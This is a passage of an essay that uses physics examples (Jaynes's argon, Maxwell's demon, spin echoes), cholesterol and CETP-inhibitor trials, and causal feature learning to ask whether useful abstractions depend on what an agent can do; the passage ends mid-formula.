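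Soto was not satisfied. Knowing the pressure gives practically no information about where the molecule is, so a grouping of micro-states by pressure and a grouping by the molecule's position cut across each other. Why should an agent that cares about the second grouping track the first? Wentworth replied that agents don't get to choose freely. Their observations determine which micro-states they can tell apart, and observations of limited precision already select pressure, volume and temperature. The only remaining choice is to throw away even more. Soto then pointed out that agents with different sensors could have different natural abstractions on this account, and Wentworth agreed. (They went on to discuss agents that build new instruments, which a later section takes up.)

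As a reply about goals, this seems right to me only if nobody touches the gas between the two measurements. In that case, wanting to know where a molecule is doesn't make its position predictable.

Suppose instead that an agent can act in between. It sees which half of the container the molecule is in and slides a partition across the middle. The molecule now stays in that half, so a rough observation today predicts which half it will be in next week. Collisions would otherwise have erased that information, but the partition makes which half the molecule is in a conserved quantity.

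### Two kinds of argon

The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, gives a fuller example of how new means of control change the description of a gas. He imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which are identical except that only A2 dissolves in a rare substance called Whifnium. Until Whifnium is discovered, chemists cannot tell the two kinds apart or prepare either one separately, and they correctly predict every measurement they can make by treating argon as a single gas.

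Suppose half a mole of A1 is on the left of a partition and half a mole of A2 is on the right, in equal volumes at 300 kelvin (about 27 °C). A mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules. If someone pulls out the partition, the two kinds mix, but the temperature, pressure and energy stay the same, so a chemist without Whifnium would see no change.

A chemist who has Whifnium can place a piston made of it beside the partition before removing the partition. A2 passes through the piston and soon presses equally on both sides. A1 can't pass through, so it pushes the piston slowly across the container while heat from the surroundings keeps the temperature steady. The work done is n₁RT ln(V/V₁), where n₁ is the number of moles of A1, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), T is the temperature, and V/V₁ is the factor by which A1 expands, here 2. This comes to 0.5 × 8.314 × 300 × 0.693, or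 about 0.86 kilojoules.

That is only half of the work the chemist could get, because A2 has spread out without pushing anything. A second piston, made of a substance that lets A1 through and blocks A2, moves the other way and yields another 0.86 kilojoules. The total is RT ln 2, about 1.7 kilojoules, enough to lift a 70-kilogram person two and a half metres. Without the pistons, the chemist could get no work from the same container.

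The two chemists also assign different entropies to the gas. The entropy of a macroscopic state measures how many micro-states are compatible with it. For the chemist with Whifnium, mixing raises the entropy by R ln 2, about 5.8 joules per kelvin, and multiplying this by the temperature gives the work the pistons can extract. For the other chemist, the entropy doesn't change. Jaynes insists that neither is wrong, even though the atoms have the same positions and velocities for both. Entropy belongs to a class of micro-states, and the variables an experimenter observes or controls determine the class.

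He credits this to the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs, who had noticed in the 1870s that mixing two different gases raises the entropy by the same amount however similar they are, but that mixing two samples of the same gas doesn't raise it at all. Asking what it would take to undo the mixing resolves the apparent paradox. If the samples are the same gas, putting the partition back restores the original macroscopic state, but if they are different gases, someone has to sort the molecules. McGlynn (2025), writing about how to teach the subject, calls Jaynes's treatment logically consistent. Something close to Jaynes's story happened with the discovery of isotopes, atoms of one element with different masses, which left textbook writers confused about whether to count the entropy of mixing them.

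The chemist with the pistons can seem to break the second law of thermodynamics, by which the total entropy of an isolated system doesn't fall, in front of the other chemist. Both have thermometers, pressure gauges and instruments for measuring heat. The second chemist sees 1.7 kilojoules of heat from the surroundings turn entirely into work, while the argon ends up with the same temperature, pressure and energy as before. Jaynes recommends that anyone who sees such a thing look for a variable they have left out. A third chemist, with a substance that separates A2 into two further kinds, could fool both of them. The second law therefore holds only relative to the manipulations an experimenter has in mind.

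### What the chemists still agree on

The chemists disagree about entropy but not about temperature or pressure. The inverse of temperature is the rate at which entropy rises with energy, and pressure divided by temperature is the rate at which it rises with volume. The chemists' entropies for the mixed argon differ by R ln 2 at every energy and volume. This constant difference affects neither rate, so both chemists calculate the same temperature and pressure. The chemist with Whifnium also needs both to work out what the pistons will yield.

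Jaynes counts energy and mass as properties of the micro-state, which don't depend on anyone's choice of variables. Energy is on Wentworth's list too, and entropy isn't, so the two views conflict less than one might expect. The number of molecules is harder, because it's unclear whether an agent should track one number for argon or two.

A defender of natural abstractions can reply that there were always two amounts to track, because collisions never turn A1 into A2 and so the amount of each is conserved. By the standard of *The Telephone Theorem*, both amounts survive whether or not anyone has discovered Whifnium. This is a fair point about the gas, but before the discovery, an agent had no way to learn the two amounts and nothing to gain from knowing them. If the list of natural abstractions must include every hidden difference that some future substance might reveal, nobody can write it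 down in advance, and it may be long.

### Heat, work and Maxwell's demon

The philosopher of physics Wayne Myrvold argues more generally that the distinction between heat and work is relative to an agent's means. Roughly, work is energy that an agent can direct, such as the motion of a piston, and heat is energy in molecular motions that the agent can't direct. The example of the two argons fits this view well, since new pistons let a chemist direct energy that they couldn't direct before.

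Maxwell's demon is the extreme case. The lecture notes *Large deviations, entropy and statistical physics* (Tel Aviv University, 2010) trace it to an 1867 letter in which James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being at a door between two halves of a container of gas. If it opens the door only for fast molecules going one way and slow ones going the other, one half heats up and the other cools. If it lets molecules through only from left to right, they all collect on the right. When a mole of gas collected in one half at 300 kelvin expands to fill the container again, it can do RT ln 2 of work, the same 1.7 kilojoules as the argon.

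The demon has to know the position and velocity of each molecule near the door, which temperature and pressure don't specify. Chaos does little to support the observer-independent account here, because the demon acts on each molecule while its information about that molecule is still accurate and doesn't need to predict anything beyond the next collision.

Physics may not allow such an agent. On the usual analysis, a real demon would have to do at least as much work to clear its memory as it gained by sorting. Katie Robertson concluded in a 2021 article that modern research on quantum foundations had ruled out the demons for good, but Jeener (2023), in *More on the demons of thermodynamics*, calls that conclusion optimistic and controversial. Having to clear its memory doesn't make temperature and pressure a sufficient summary for the demon, but it does make an agent that sorts a whole gas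 this way a less attractive model of anything real.

### A pulse that brings back a lost signal

An agent can make microscopic detail matter without a demon's control over single particles. Erwin Hahn showed this in 1950 with a simple magnetic pulse. *The Spin-Echo System Reconsidered* (Lavis, 2004) describes his experiment, which used liquids whose molecules contain hydrogen. Each hydrogen nucleus acts as a tiny magnet, or *spin*.

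A magnetic field first lines up the spins, and a pulse then turns them by 90 degrees, so that they all point in the same sideways direction and produce a strong signal. The spins rotate around the field, some faster than others because the field is slightly uneven across the sample. They point in increasingly different directions until their contributions cancel and the signal vanishes.

After a time τ, a second pulse replaces each spin's angle with its mirror image, so that a spin 30 degrees ahead of the starting direction is now 30 degrees behind it. The spins keep rotating at the same speeds as before. A spin with speed ω has turned through ωτ by the time of the pulse, which changes its angle to −ωτ. After another τ, it has turned through another ωτ and is back at zero. This holds for every speed, so all the spins line up again at time 2τ and the signal returns.

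Three spins are enough to check this, with τ equal to one second:

| Speed (degrees per second) | Angle after 1 s | Angle just after the pulse | Angle after 2 s with the pulse | Angle after 2 s without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 240 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 360 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 480 | 120 | 240 | 0 | 240 |

The signal is the average of the cosines of the angles. After one second it is 0, both just before and just after the pulse. After two seconds it is back to its full value of 1 with the pulse, and 0 without it. Three spins with these speeds would also line up without a pulse after three seconds, but a large number with random speeds would take far too long to wait for. Lavis simulated 500 spins with random speeds. Their signal quickly fell from 1 to small fluctuations around 0, and it returned to 1 after he reflected the angles.

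Two samples can give no signal for different reasons. The spins in one were all aligned a second ago and have since fanned out, while those in the other have always had random angles. An agent without the pulse can treat the samples as the same, because neither will give a signal in any reasonable time. An agent with the pulse can't, because the pulse will produce an echo only in the first sample. Both agents have the same detector, so their action-relative partitions differ only because of the pulse.

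The second agent doesn't have to know all the angles, however. It can predict the echo from when the spins were last aligned and how strongly. A defender of natural abstractions could cite this as support, since the more capable agent adds only two numbers to its description, and anyone who understands how spins rotate could work out which ones.

But the echo is also a problem for the telephone theorem, which relies on lost information never coming back. In the experiment, the reading at τ contains almost no information about the starting alignment, but the reading at 2τ contains a lot. So the readings don't form the kind of chain the theorem requires, in which each reading depends only on the one before it. The full micro-states do form such a chain, but if the spins don't interact with anything else, no information is lost at any step, so the theorem gives no summary shorter than the whole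 micro-state. A short summary requires a limit on what an agent can read out of the spins, and the pulse changes that limit.

### How much the pulse can recover

Real echoes are weaker than the original signal because neighbouring spins affect one another and the rest of the material disturbs them, and Hahn's pulse doesn't undo either effect. Suppose these disturbances halve the recoverable signal every second. A pulse after one second then gives an echo at two seconds with a quarter of the original strength. A pulse after ten seconds gives an echo at twenty seconds with about a millionth of the original strength, which is probably lost in noise. For spins left long enough, agents with and without the pulse can use the same summary again.

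Even this limit depends partly on technique. Lavis mentions 1971 experiments in which Rhim, Pines and Waugh produced echoes in interacting spins. Anastopoulos and Savvidou (2010), in *Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes*, note that the more complex echoes also reverse the effects of the interactions. An agent with a better sequence of pulses can therefore recover some of what is permanently lost to an agent with only Hahn's pulse.

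Nobody can do the same with an ordinary gas. Lavis points out that spins that don't interact are mathematically equivalent to particles that bounce between two walls without hitting one another. If a spin's speed is slightly off, the resulting error grows only in proportion to time. If somebody reversed the velocities of all the molecules in a real gas, slight errors would grow tenfold or more with each collision, and the gas would soon stop retracing its path. The chaos in Wentworth's example therefore limits what agents can do as well as what they can predict.

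### The dispute over entropy

The echo has also led to a long dispute about *coarse-grained entropy*. To calculate it, physicists divide the possible states of a spin into small cells, each covering a range of angles and speeds, and measure how evenly the spins are spread over the cells. This entropy rises as the spins fan out, whereas an entropy calculated from the exact distribution never changes, because the motion only rearranges the distribution.

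John Blatt argued in 1959 that coarse-graining depends on finer measurements being impracticable, and that the spin echo shows they can be made. T. M. Ridderbos and Michael Redhead renewed the criticism in 1998, pointing out that the coarse-grained entropy is close to its maximum just before the second pulse. By that description the sample is practically in equilibrium, and the echo would be "completely miraculous". They concluded that real irreversibility comes from the environment, which gradually destroys the correlations that an echo needs.

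Lavis replies that there are two ways to track coarse-grained entropy over time. The first is to follow the exact distribution and coarse-grain it only to calculate the entropy. The entropy then rises until the pulse and falls afterwards, so the echo is expected. The second is to coarse-grain the distribution, discard the detail, let the result evolve, and repeat. The entropy then never falls, but the information needed to predict the echo is lost. Lavis considers the first method standard and thinks Ridderbos and Redhead had something like the second in mind. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) gives the same reply.

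He sees no conflict with the second law either, as long as the law is taken to make a fall in entropy very improbable, not impossible. States that lead to an echo are rare, and in his simulations, small random changes to the spins' speeds at the time of the pulse prevent the echo. Preparing such a state from scratch would take a Maxwell's demon, but an experimenter can produce one by letting the spins fan out by themselves and then reflecting them all with one pulse.

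Anastopoulos and Savvidou argue that the entropy appears to fall only because the description leaves out the molecules' positions. The field is uneven, so each spin's angle depends on its position. As the spins fan out, their original order becomes a correlation between angle and position, which the second pulse allows to turn back into alignment. If the macroscopic state includes positions as well as angles, its entropy stays constant while the spins fan out and realign. Only the irreversible disturbances raise the entropy, and the weakening of the echo measures the increase.

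This is the search for a missing variable that Jaynes recommended. Anastopoulos and Savvidou justify the new variable by the physics of the sample, not by what an experimenter can do, which favours the observer-independent account. Even so, an agent without the pulse could use Lavis's second method, discard the correlations and still predict every signal it will see. Although the correlations exist for both agents, only the agent with the pulse has a reason to track them.

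### Additions to a shared description

In these examples, more control adds variables to the description of a system. The chemist with Whifnium adds the amounts of the two argons on each side, and the experimenter with a pulse adds the time since the spins were aligned. Temperature and pressure remain useful to every agent here that handles a gas, except the demon, which controls single molecules. An observer-independent account would predict that some variables stay useful across agents in this way, and an action-relative account would predict that more control adds others.

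The stable core is weaker evidence than it looks, because the better-equipped agents could also do everything the others could. The refinement rule therefore required their partitions to preserve every distinction the others drew. A harder test would use agents that can each do something the other can't. Suppose argon varied in two independent ways, and one chemist's pistons separated it by the first property while another's separated it by the second. Each chemist would add a variable that the other could not work out, as Alice and Bob did with buttons P and Q, but they would still share temperature and pressure.

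There are two possible explanations for that. Chaos may leave nothing else in a gas worth tracking for long, as Wentworth argues. Or the chemists may agree because both can still heat, cool and compress a gas, and those actions change its temperature and pressure. The gas examples fit both explanations, since every agent in them that uses temperature and pressure can also heat, cool and compress the gas.

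## Cholesterol and the ways of changing it

Once a gas has settled, its temperature, volume and number of molecules determine its pressure, no matter how it was heated. Blood cholesterol helps predict heart disease, but the effect of changing it depends on the method used.

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) contributes to the plaque that clogs arteries, while high-density lipoprotein (HDL) carries some cholesterol back to the liver. A total cholesterol reading includes the cholesterol in both, plus a smaller amount in other particles. In their 2004 paper *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who see that people with high totals get more heart disease and recommend low-cholesterol diets, without knowing that there are two kinds. The diets lower the two kinds in different proportions, so experiments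 with them give conflicting results. Setting a variable is an *ambiguous manipulation* when its value doesn't determine the values of the underlying variables that produce the effect. Spirtes and Scheines call their story hypothetical, but *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* presents it as history, in which some diet experiments found that a higher total protected the heart.

### Two ways to lower the total

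Spirtes and Scheines give invented figures in which LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. The last column follows from their assumption that 20 per cent of people have high HDL and, independently, 40 per cent have high LDL.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 48% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 32% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 12% |
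| High | High | High | 30% | 8% |

Suppose a patient has high LDL and high HDL, and her risk is 30 per cent. Lowering her LDL brings her total cholesterol down to medium and cuts her risk to 10 per cent. Lowering her HDL instead also brings the total down to medium, but raises her risk to 80 per cent.

This breaks the consistency condition, which requires the detailed and coarse models to agree about the result. Both treatments translate into the same coarse action, "set the total to medium", but the detailed model gives a different risk for each treatment, while the coarse model can give only one. The translation is not at fault, and neither is adding the two levels together. Reversing the causal arrow doesn't help. Jørgensen and colleagues work through a similar example and find that a model in which heart disease causes total cholesterol is also invalid.

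*Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) shows why nobody can set total cholesterol and leave everything else alone. The total equals the sum of its parts by definition, so raising it means changing at least one part, and an instruction to raise the total doesn't specify which.

Another option is to average over the ways people are likely to carry out the instruction. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) add an *intervention distribution* to the coarse model, which gives the probability of each detailed action behind a coarse one. In their thermostat example, "Set the room to 70°F" could mean making one corner very hot and leaving the rest freezing, but anyone who knows that the heater has a fan can in practice ignore that possibility. For the patient above, suppose that a fraction p of people told to lower their total cholesterol do so by lowering HDL.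 Their average risk is then 10 + 70p per cent, which exceeds the original 30 per cent when p is above two-sevenths. The same advice would therefore reduce average risk in a town where one person in ten lowers HDL, but increase it in a town where one in three does.

A randomised trial in either town would give a clear answer, but Spirtes and Scheines point out that its results would not show that the answer depended on how participants lowered their total cholesterol.

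### What a bystander could notice

Observation alone can sometimes reveal the problem. Suppose that in the same invented population, another illness affects 90 per cent of people with high HDL and 20 per cent of those with low HDL. Among people with medium total cholesterol, 36 per cent of those with this illness would then get heart disease, compared with 77 per cent of those without it. Someone who had never heard of HDL could notice this gap and suspect that total cholesterol leaves out something important.

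Spirtes and Scheines contrast this with a population in which the risk of heart disease is 10, 30 or 80 per cent when total cholesterol is low, medium or high, whichever kind of cholesterol makes up the total. The gap then disappears, and setting the total has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on the other illness, which depends on HDL alone.

Total cholesterol is therefore a less clean example than its fame suggests, because the total is a poor target for action but also omits information that would improve a forecast. In the first population, even a forecaster who never treats anyone would want the two levels separately, since they distinguish a risk of 10 per cent from one of 80 per cent. HDL is the better test case because it predicts heart disease well.

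### Drugs that raise HDL

People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, so for years raising HDL looked like an obvious treatment. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL and into other particles, including LDL. Blocking CETP raises HDL and usually lowers LDL, and both changes should have helped. Four large trials randomly assigned patients to a CETP inhibitor or a comparison group. Most patients in both groups also took a statin, the standard LDL-lowering drug.

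| Drug and year | Patients | Median follow-up | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Main cardiovascular outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, 2007 | 15,067 | 18 months | Up 72% | Down 25% | 25% more events |
| Dalcetrapib, 2012 | 15,871 | 31 months | Up 31–40% | Little change | No clear difference |
| Evacetrapib, 2017 | 12,092 | 26 months | Up 133% | Down 31% | No difference |
| Anacetrapib, 2017 | 30,449 | 4.1 years | Up 104% | Non-HDL down 18% | 9% fewer events |

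*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter et al., 2007) reported 93 deaths among patients who took torcetrapib with a statin and 59 among those who took the statin alone. The sponsor stopped the trial early.

Dalcetrapib comes closest to a test of raising HDL alone, because it barely affected LDL. *Effects of Dalcetrapib in Patients with a Recent Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Schwartz et al., 2012) found no benefit. In *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* (Lincoff et al., 2017), evacetrapib more than doubled patients' HDL, but 12.9 per cent of them had a cardiovascular event, compared with 12.8 per cent on placebo.

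Anacetrapib reduced events by 9 per cent, as the REVEAL Collaborative Group (2017) reported in *Effects of Anacetrapib in Patients with Atherosclerotic Vascular Disease*. It doubled HDL cholesterol, but it also lowered non-HDL cholesterol (the total minus HDL) by about 0.44 millimoles per litre, which is enough to explain almost all of the benefit. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) uses a hazard ratio from earlier trials of 0.82 for each millimole per litre reduction in non-HDL cholesterol, meaning that the rate of events falls by about 18 per cent. A reduction of 0.44 millimoles per litre would then give a hazard ratio of 0.82 to the power 0.44, or about 8 per cent fewer events.

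### Was torcetrapib simply toxic?

The first trial's result has a good rival explanation. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 millimetres of mercury and also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The drug raises blood pressure even in rodents that naturally lack CETP, so this effect can't come from blocking the protein. The other three drugs had much smaller effects on blood pressure, and none increased cardiovascular events.

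Higher blood pressure probably caused only part of the 25 per cent increase in events. The figures in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* imply about 2.5 per cent more events for each extra millimetre of mercury, or 14 per cent more for 5.4 millimetres, before counting any benefit from lower LDL. Aldosterone or some other side effect may explain the rest, and chance may explain part of it, since the trial's margin of error ran from 9 to 44 per cent.

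I find the side-effect explanation of torcetrapib's harm convincing. It means we can learn little about HDL from the drug, since it changed several other things too. But it doesn't make HDL a promising target, because dalcetrapib and evacetrapib lacked most of these side effects and still didn't help.

### Genes as an experiment

Some people carry gene variants that raise their HDL without any drug. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight et al., 2012) used Mendelian randomisation, which relies on the fact that children inherit gene variants more or less at random. People with a variant that raises HDL should therefore resemble everyone else in most other respects.

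One genetic variant raises HDL by about 0.14 millimoles per litre. From the ordinary correlation between HDL and heart attacks, we would expect its carriers to have 13 per cent fewer heart attacks. Voight and colleagues compared 20,913 people who had had a heart attack with 95,407 who hadn't, and found that carriers had almost the same odds of a heart attack as non-carriers (a ratio of 0.99, with a margin of error from 0.88 to 1.11).

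They then combined 14 common variants that affect HDL but not other blood fats. In ordinary data, one standard deviation more HDL goes with 38 per cent lower odds of a heart attack. The same increase caused by the variants went with 7 per cent lower odds, with a margin of error from 32 per cent lower to 26 per cent higher. This range allows for a modest benefit, but not one as large as the correlation suggests. Variants that raise LDL did increase heart attacks, so the method can detect an effect.

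*Lost in Aggregation* shows, however, that a gene may not stand in for a drug if the variable has hidden components. Suppose a gene changes component j by δⱼ, each unit of that component changes the outcome by βⱼ, and these effects add up. The method's estimate is then (Σ βⱼδⱼ) / (Σ δⱼ), which is the effect of changing the components in the same proportions as the gene does. If HDL comes in a protective form and a useless one, a gene that raises only the useless form gives an estimate of zero, even though a drug that raised the protective form would work. According to *Lost in Aggregation*, it is implausible that a real policy would happen to match the gene's proportions.

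HDL particles differ in size and in the proteins they carry, so this objection applies to Voight and colleagues' study. It would be stronger if that study were the only evidence, but the variants and the drugs raise HDL by several different routes, and it would be quite a coincidence if all of them missed the protective form.

Genetic studies and drug trials can also conflict in the opposite direction. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is an LDL-like particle with an extra protein attached, and genetic studies have long supported it as a cause of heart disease. Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, reports that pelacarsen, a drug that lowers Lp(a), did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events in a trial of 8,323 patients who already had the disease. Ray, a cardiovascular researcher at Imperial College London, still considers Lp(a) a cause.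 He suggests that treatment may have to start earlier, last longer or begin from higher levels. Genes affect Lp(a) from birth, long before a patient starts taking a drug, so "lower Lp(a)" may be ambiguous about timing, much as "lower total cholesterol" is ambiguous about components.

### When the route hardly matters

LDL looks much closer to a variable that one can change without specifying how. Ray told Campbell that lowering LDL by five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular events, and that the benefit depends on how far LDL falls. This is good evidence for the observer-independent account, because researchers with quite different drugs would all find that LDL matters.

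Evacetrapib is an exception, since it lowered LDL cholesterol by 31 per cent without any benefit. One explanation is that two years was too short. Another is that LDL cholesterol combines two quantities, the number of particles and the amount of cholesterol in each. Statins reduce both, so a doctor who has only statins can treat them as one variable. *Association of Genetic Variants Related to CETP Inhibitors and Statins With Lipoprotein Levels and Cardiovascular Risk* (Ference and colleagues, 2017) examined people whose genes imitate a statin and a CETP inhibitor combined. Their LDL cholesterol was lower than their particle count would suggest, and their risk followed the particle count. Evacetrapib, a CETP inhibitor, also reduced the number of particles by much less than the cholesterol in them. The new kind of drug thus gave doctors a reason, which older drugs had not, to treat the two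 quantities as separate variables.

The newest CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, shows how the thinking has changed, because its maker, NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), presents it as an LDL-lowering drug. In BROADWAY, a trial designed mainly to measure LDL, patients on obicetrapib had 21 per cent fewer cardiovascular events over one year, but there were too few events to rule out chance, according to MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears*. PREVAIL, a trial of more than 9,500 patients with cardiovascular disease, should settle whether the drug prevents events, and an independent board expects to review interim data in early 2027. The European Commission has approved the drug but still requires PREVAIL's final results, as reported in secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval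 worldwide* (2026). Even a clear success wouldn't show that raising HDL prevents events, because obicetrapib also lowers LDL.

### A forecaster and two doctors

Suppose a forecaster and two doctors see the same blood tests. The forecaster works for an insurer and never treats anyone. Her risk score should include HDL even if HDL does nothing for the arteries, because low HDL often accompanies smoking, obesity and diabetes.

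One doctor can recommend only one diet, which lowers LDL by three units for every unit it lowers HDL. He can follow a patient's progress from total cholesterol alone, because LDL and HDL fall in a fixed ratio. But his results don't carry over to a diet that lowers both equally. If only LDL matters, lowering the total by four units with that second diet gives about two-thirds of the benefit, because LDL falls by two units instead of three.

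The other doctor has a separate drug for each component, so she needs to know both levels. She also has to distinguish a patient with naturally high HDL from one whose HDL is high because of a drug. The forecaster can treat these patients as the same, but her score would rate the second as safer than he is. The score works for the forecaster as long as nobody prescribes such drugs.

Someone who believes in natural abstractions could reasonably reply that all three people are summarising the same particles and processes, which closer study reveals to everyone. The insurer's forecaster can read about the failed trials and correct her score without ever prescribing a drug. The evidence doesn't have to come from drugs either, since Voight and colleagues found that HDL was a doubtful target without treating anyone. On this view, the three people differ only in which abstractions they pick from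 a shared set.

The reply works well for LDL, where finer study has led to particle counts that both forecasters and doctors can use. For HDL, nobody has yet found the finer variable. A leading candidate was efflux capacity, a measure of how well a person's HDL draws cholesterol out of cells. *HDL Cholesterol Efflux Capacity and Incident Cardiovascular Events* (Rohatgi et al., 2014) found that it predicted events better than the HDL level did. *Apolipoprotein A1 Infusions and Cardiovascular Outcomes after Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Gibson et al., 2024) reported a trial in which 18,219 patients received infusions of either a placebo or a treatment that increases efflux capacity. The treatment did not significantly reduce events over 90 days. Efflux capacity may be another variable that predicts events well but is a poor target for treatment, or 90 days may have been too short to show a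 benefit.

The reply also relies on the forecaster and the doctors reading the same journals. Their agreement about LDL shows that people can share an abstraction once somebody has found it, but not that each of them would have found it alone. (Some algorithms search for variables of this kind from a given set of interventions, so one can run them separately and compare what they find.)

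## Algorithms that learn variables from a limited set of interventions

Researchers can control exactly what data a learning algorithm gets and which interventions it can make, and then check which variables it finds. The results depend heavily on whether the algorithm can observe the whole micro-state.

### Seeing a picture and making one

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, asked which features of an image cause a viewer to respond in some way, such as pressing a key. The pixels are the micro-state, and the learner must build the macro-variable from them. It can group the images in two ways. The *observational partition* puts two images together if the response is equally likely when either appears without intervention. The *causal partition* puts them together if the response is equally likely when an experimenter shows either one and changes nothing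 else.

Their example uses pictures that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. A hidden coin toss determines whether there is a vertical bar, and it also makes the response more likely by a route that doesn't involve the picture. Another toss determines whether there is a horizontal bar, and it affects the response only because the viewer sees that bar. Suppose, for illustration, that the response has a baseline probability of 10 per cent, that a horizontal bar adds 40 percentage points, and that the hidden toss adds 30 when it produces a vertical bar.

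| Picture contains | Response if the picture turns up by itself | Response if an experimenter shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 10% | 25% |
| Vertical bar only | 40% | 25% |
| Horizontal bar only | 50% | 65% |
| Both bars | 80% | 65% |

Drawing a vertical bar doesn't change the hidden coin, so it doesn't affect the response, and the last column averages over both results of the toss. The observational partition has four groups, and the causal partition has two, each made up of whole observational groups.

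According to the *causal coarsening theorem*, this is what normally happens. For almost all sets of probabilities that produce a given observational partition, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one, which means that it may merge groups but never splits one. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible probabilities, just as a line has zero area. This is because two images with different effects can precede the response equally often only if the probabilities satisfy a certain polynomial equation. In the example, this would happen if the hidden coin also added 40 points. Pictures with only a vertical bar and pictures with only a horizontal bar would then both precede the response half the time, although showing them would produce it 30 and 70 per cent of the time respectively.

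This supports the observer-independent account. Two agents who observe the same pictures and responses start from the same observational partition, whatever actions each can take. That partition almost always contains every causal distinction that an agent with full control would need, and so any that either of them will need.

The theorem also greatly reduces the number of experiments needed. There are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels, but an experimenter needs to test only one picture from each observational group, so the example requires four experiments. These experiments are still necessary because the passive data don't show which groups to merge. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) says the theorem shows that a learner can find the causal partition from observational data, which is more than the theorem proves.

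In a simulation with the two kinds of bar, Chalupka and colleagues trained a neural network to switch the response on or off by altering pictures. At first, almost 40 per cent of its alterations failed. After twenty rounds of trying alterations and learning from the results, about 6 per cent failed, and the network had learned to leave the vertical bar alone.

### When watching is not enough

The theorem assumes that the response comes after the image and is not part of it, that there are finitely many possible images, and that an experimenter can show any of them without disturbing anything else. Later versions relax some of these assumptions. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) covers cases where both the cause and the effect have many components, and *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) handles continuous variables by sorting their values into bins.

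The assumption that the learner knows the probabilities exactly is harder to meet. If the hidden coin added 39 points instead of 40, the response would follow one kind of single-bar picture 49 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The theorem would still hold, but a learner would need about 20,000 pictures of each kind for this difference to reach twice its standard error.

"Almost all" can also mislead when somebody has tuned the system. For example, a heating controller may respond to the weather outside so well that the room stays at 20 degrees all winter. The heating setting then gives an observer no information about the room's temperature, so the observational partition groups all the settings together. But anyone who turns the heating up by hand on a mild day will find that the settings have different effects. This cancellation has zero volume in the space of possible probabilities,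 but engineers aim for it, and bodies regulate their temperature in much the same way.

The theorem covers agents that watch a process in full and can reset its starting point, but not agents whose actions bring hidden detail into view. It therefore doesn't apply to the two-bit box, where watching revealed nothing and each button revealed something different. The learner in the theorem sees every pixel, whereas nobody outside the box sees a or b. The buttons reveal part of the micro-state but don't set it to a chosen value. The magnetic pulse in the spin echo also produces a signal that passive data don't contain.

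Control gives a coarser partition here, which also seems to conflict with the refinement rule, where it gave a finer one. The causal partition is coarser because it leaves out everything an agent could use only for forecasting, such as the vertical bar. An agent that both forecasts and acts has to keep the bar, and the observational partition is then almost always exactly what it needs.

### El Niño without interventions

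The best-known test of the method used real data and no interventions. El Niño is a warming of the eastern tropical Pacific that returns every three to seven years, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) tested whether an algorithm would find these two categories by itself. They gave it 13,140 maps of average weekly wind over the equatorial Pacific between 1979 and 2014, with matching maps of sea-surface temperature. Each map had 495 grid points.

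A neural network first learned to predict the temperature map from the wind map. The algorithm then grouped wind maps that led to similar predictions, and grouped temperature maps by how common maps like them were under each class of wind. The researchers asked for four classes of wind and four of temperature, but didn't give the algorithm the dates of any El Niño.

Two of the temperature classes matched El Niño and La Niña. In the El Niño class, about 75 per cent of the weeks were more than half a degree warmer than normal in the region that the official definition uses. In the La Niña class, about 85 per cent were more than half a degree colder than normal there. The El Niño class occurred only when winds along the equator were unusually westerly, and then about a quarter of the time.

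Grouping the temperature maps by appearance alone worked less well, even with sixteen groups. When Chalupka and colleagues shuffled the weeks so that the winds no longer matched the temperatures, the four wind classes all gave the same forecast, which effectively made them one class. The categories therefore come from the relation between wind and temperature, not from how the maps look.

This shows that a variable can be useful to a learner that can't act on it. It is weaker evidence that agents with different available actions form the same variables, because neither the algorithm nor climate scientists can change the trade winds. The maps also came from a climate model that other scientists had fitted to the available records, so they were not raw measurements.

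An agent that could steer the winds would need no new categories if the coarsening theorem applied. However, the theorem covers only systems without feedback, and sea temperature also affects the wind. Chalupka and colleagues say that their variables can't be called causal without some experiments, which they suggest running inside climate models. They point out that even without experiments, the method avoids variables like total cholesterol, where the same value can have different effects.

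### Paying for control with memory

An agent might accept a little less control in exchange for a much shorter summary. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, turn this trade into a formula. Let X be the detailed variables, Y the outcome that the agent wants to control, and T the summary of X. The algorithm looks for the summary that makes

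(1 − γ) · I(X; T) − γ · I_c(Y | do(T))

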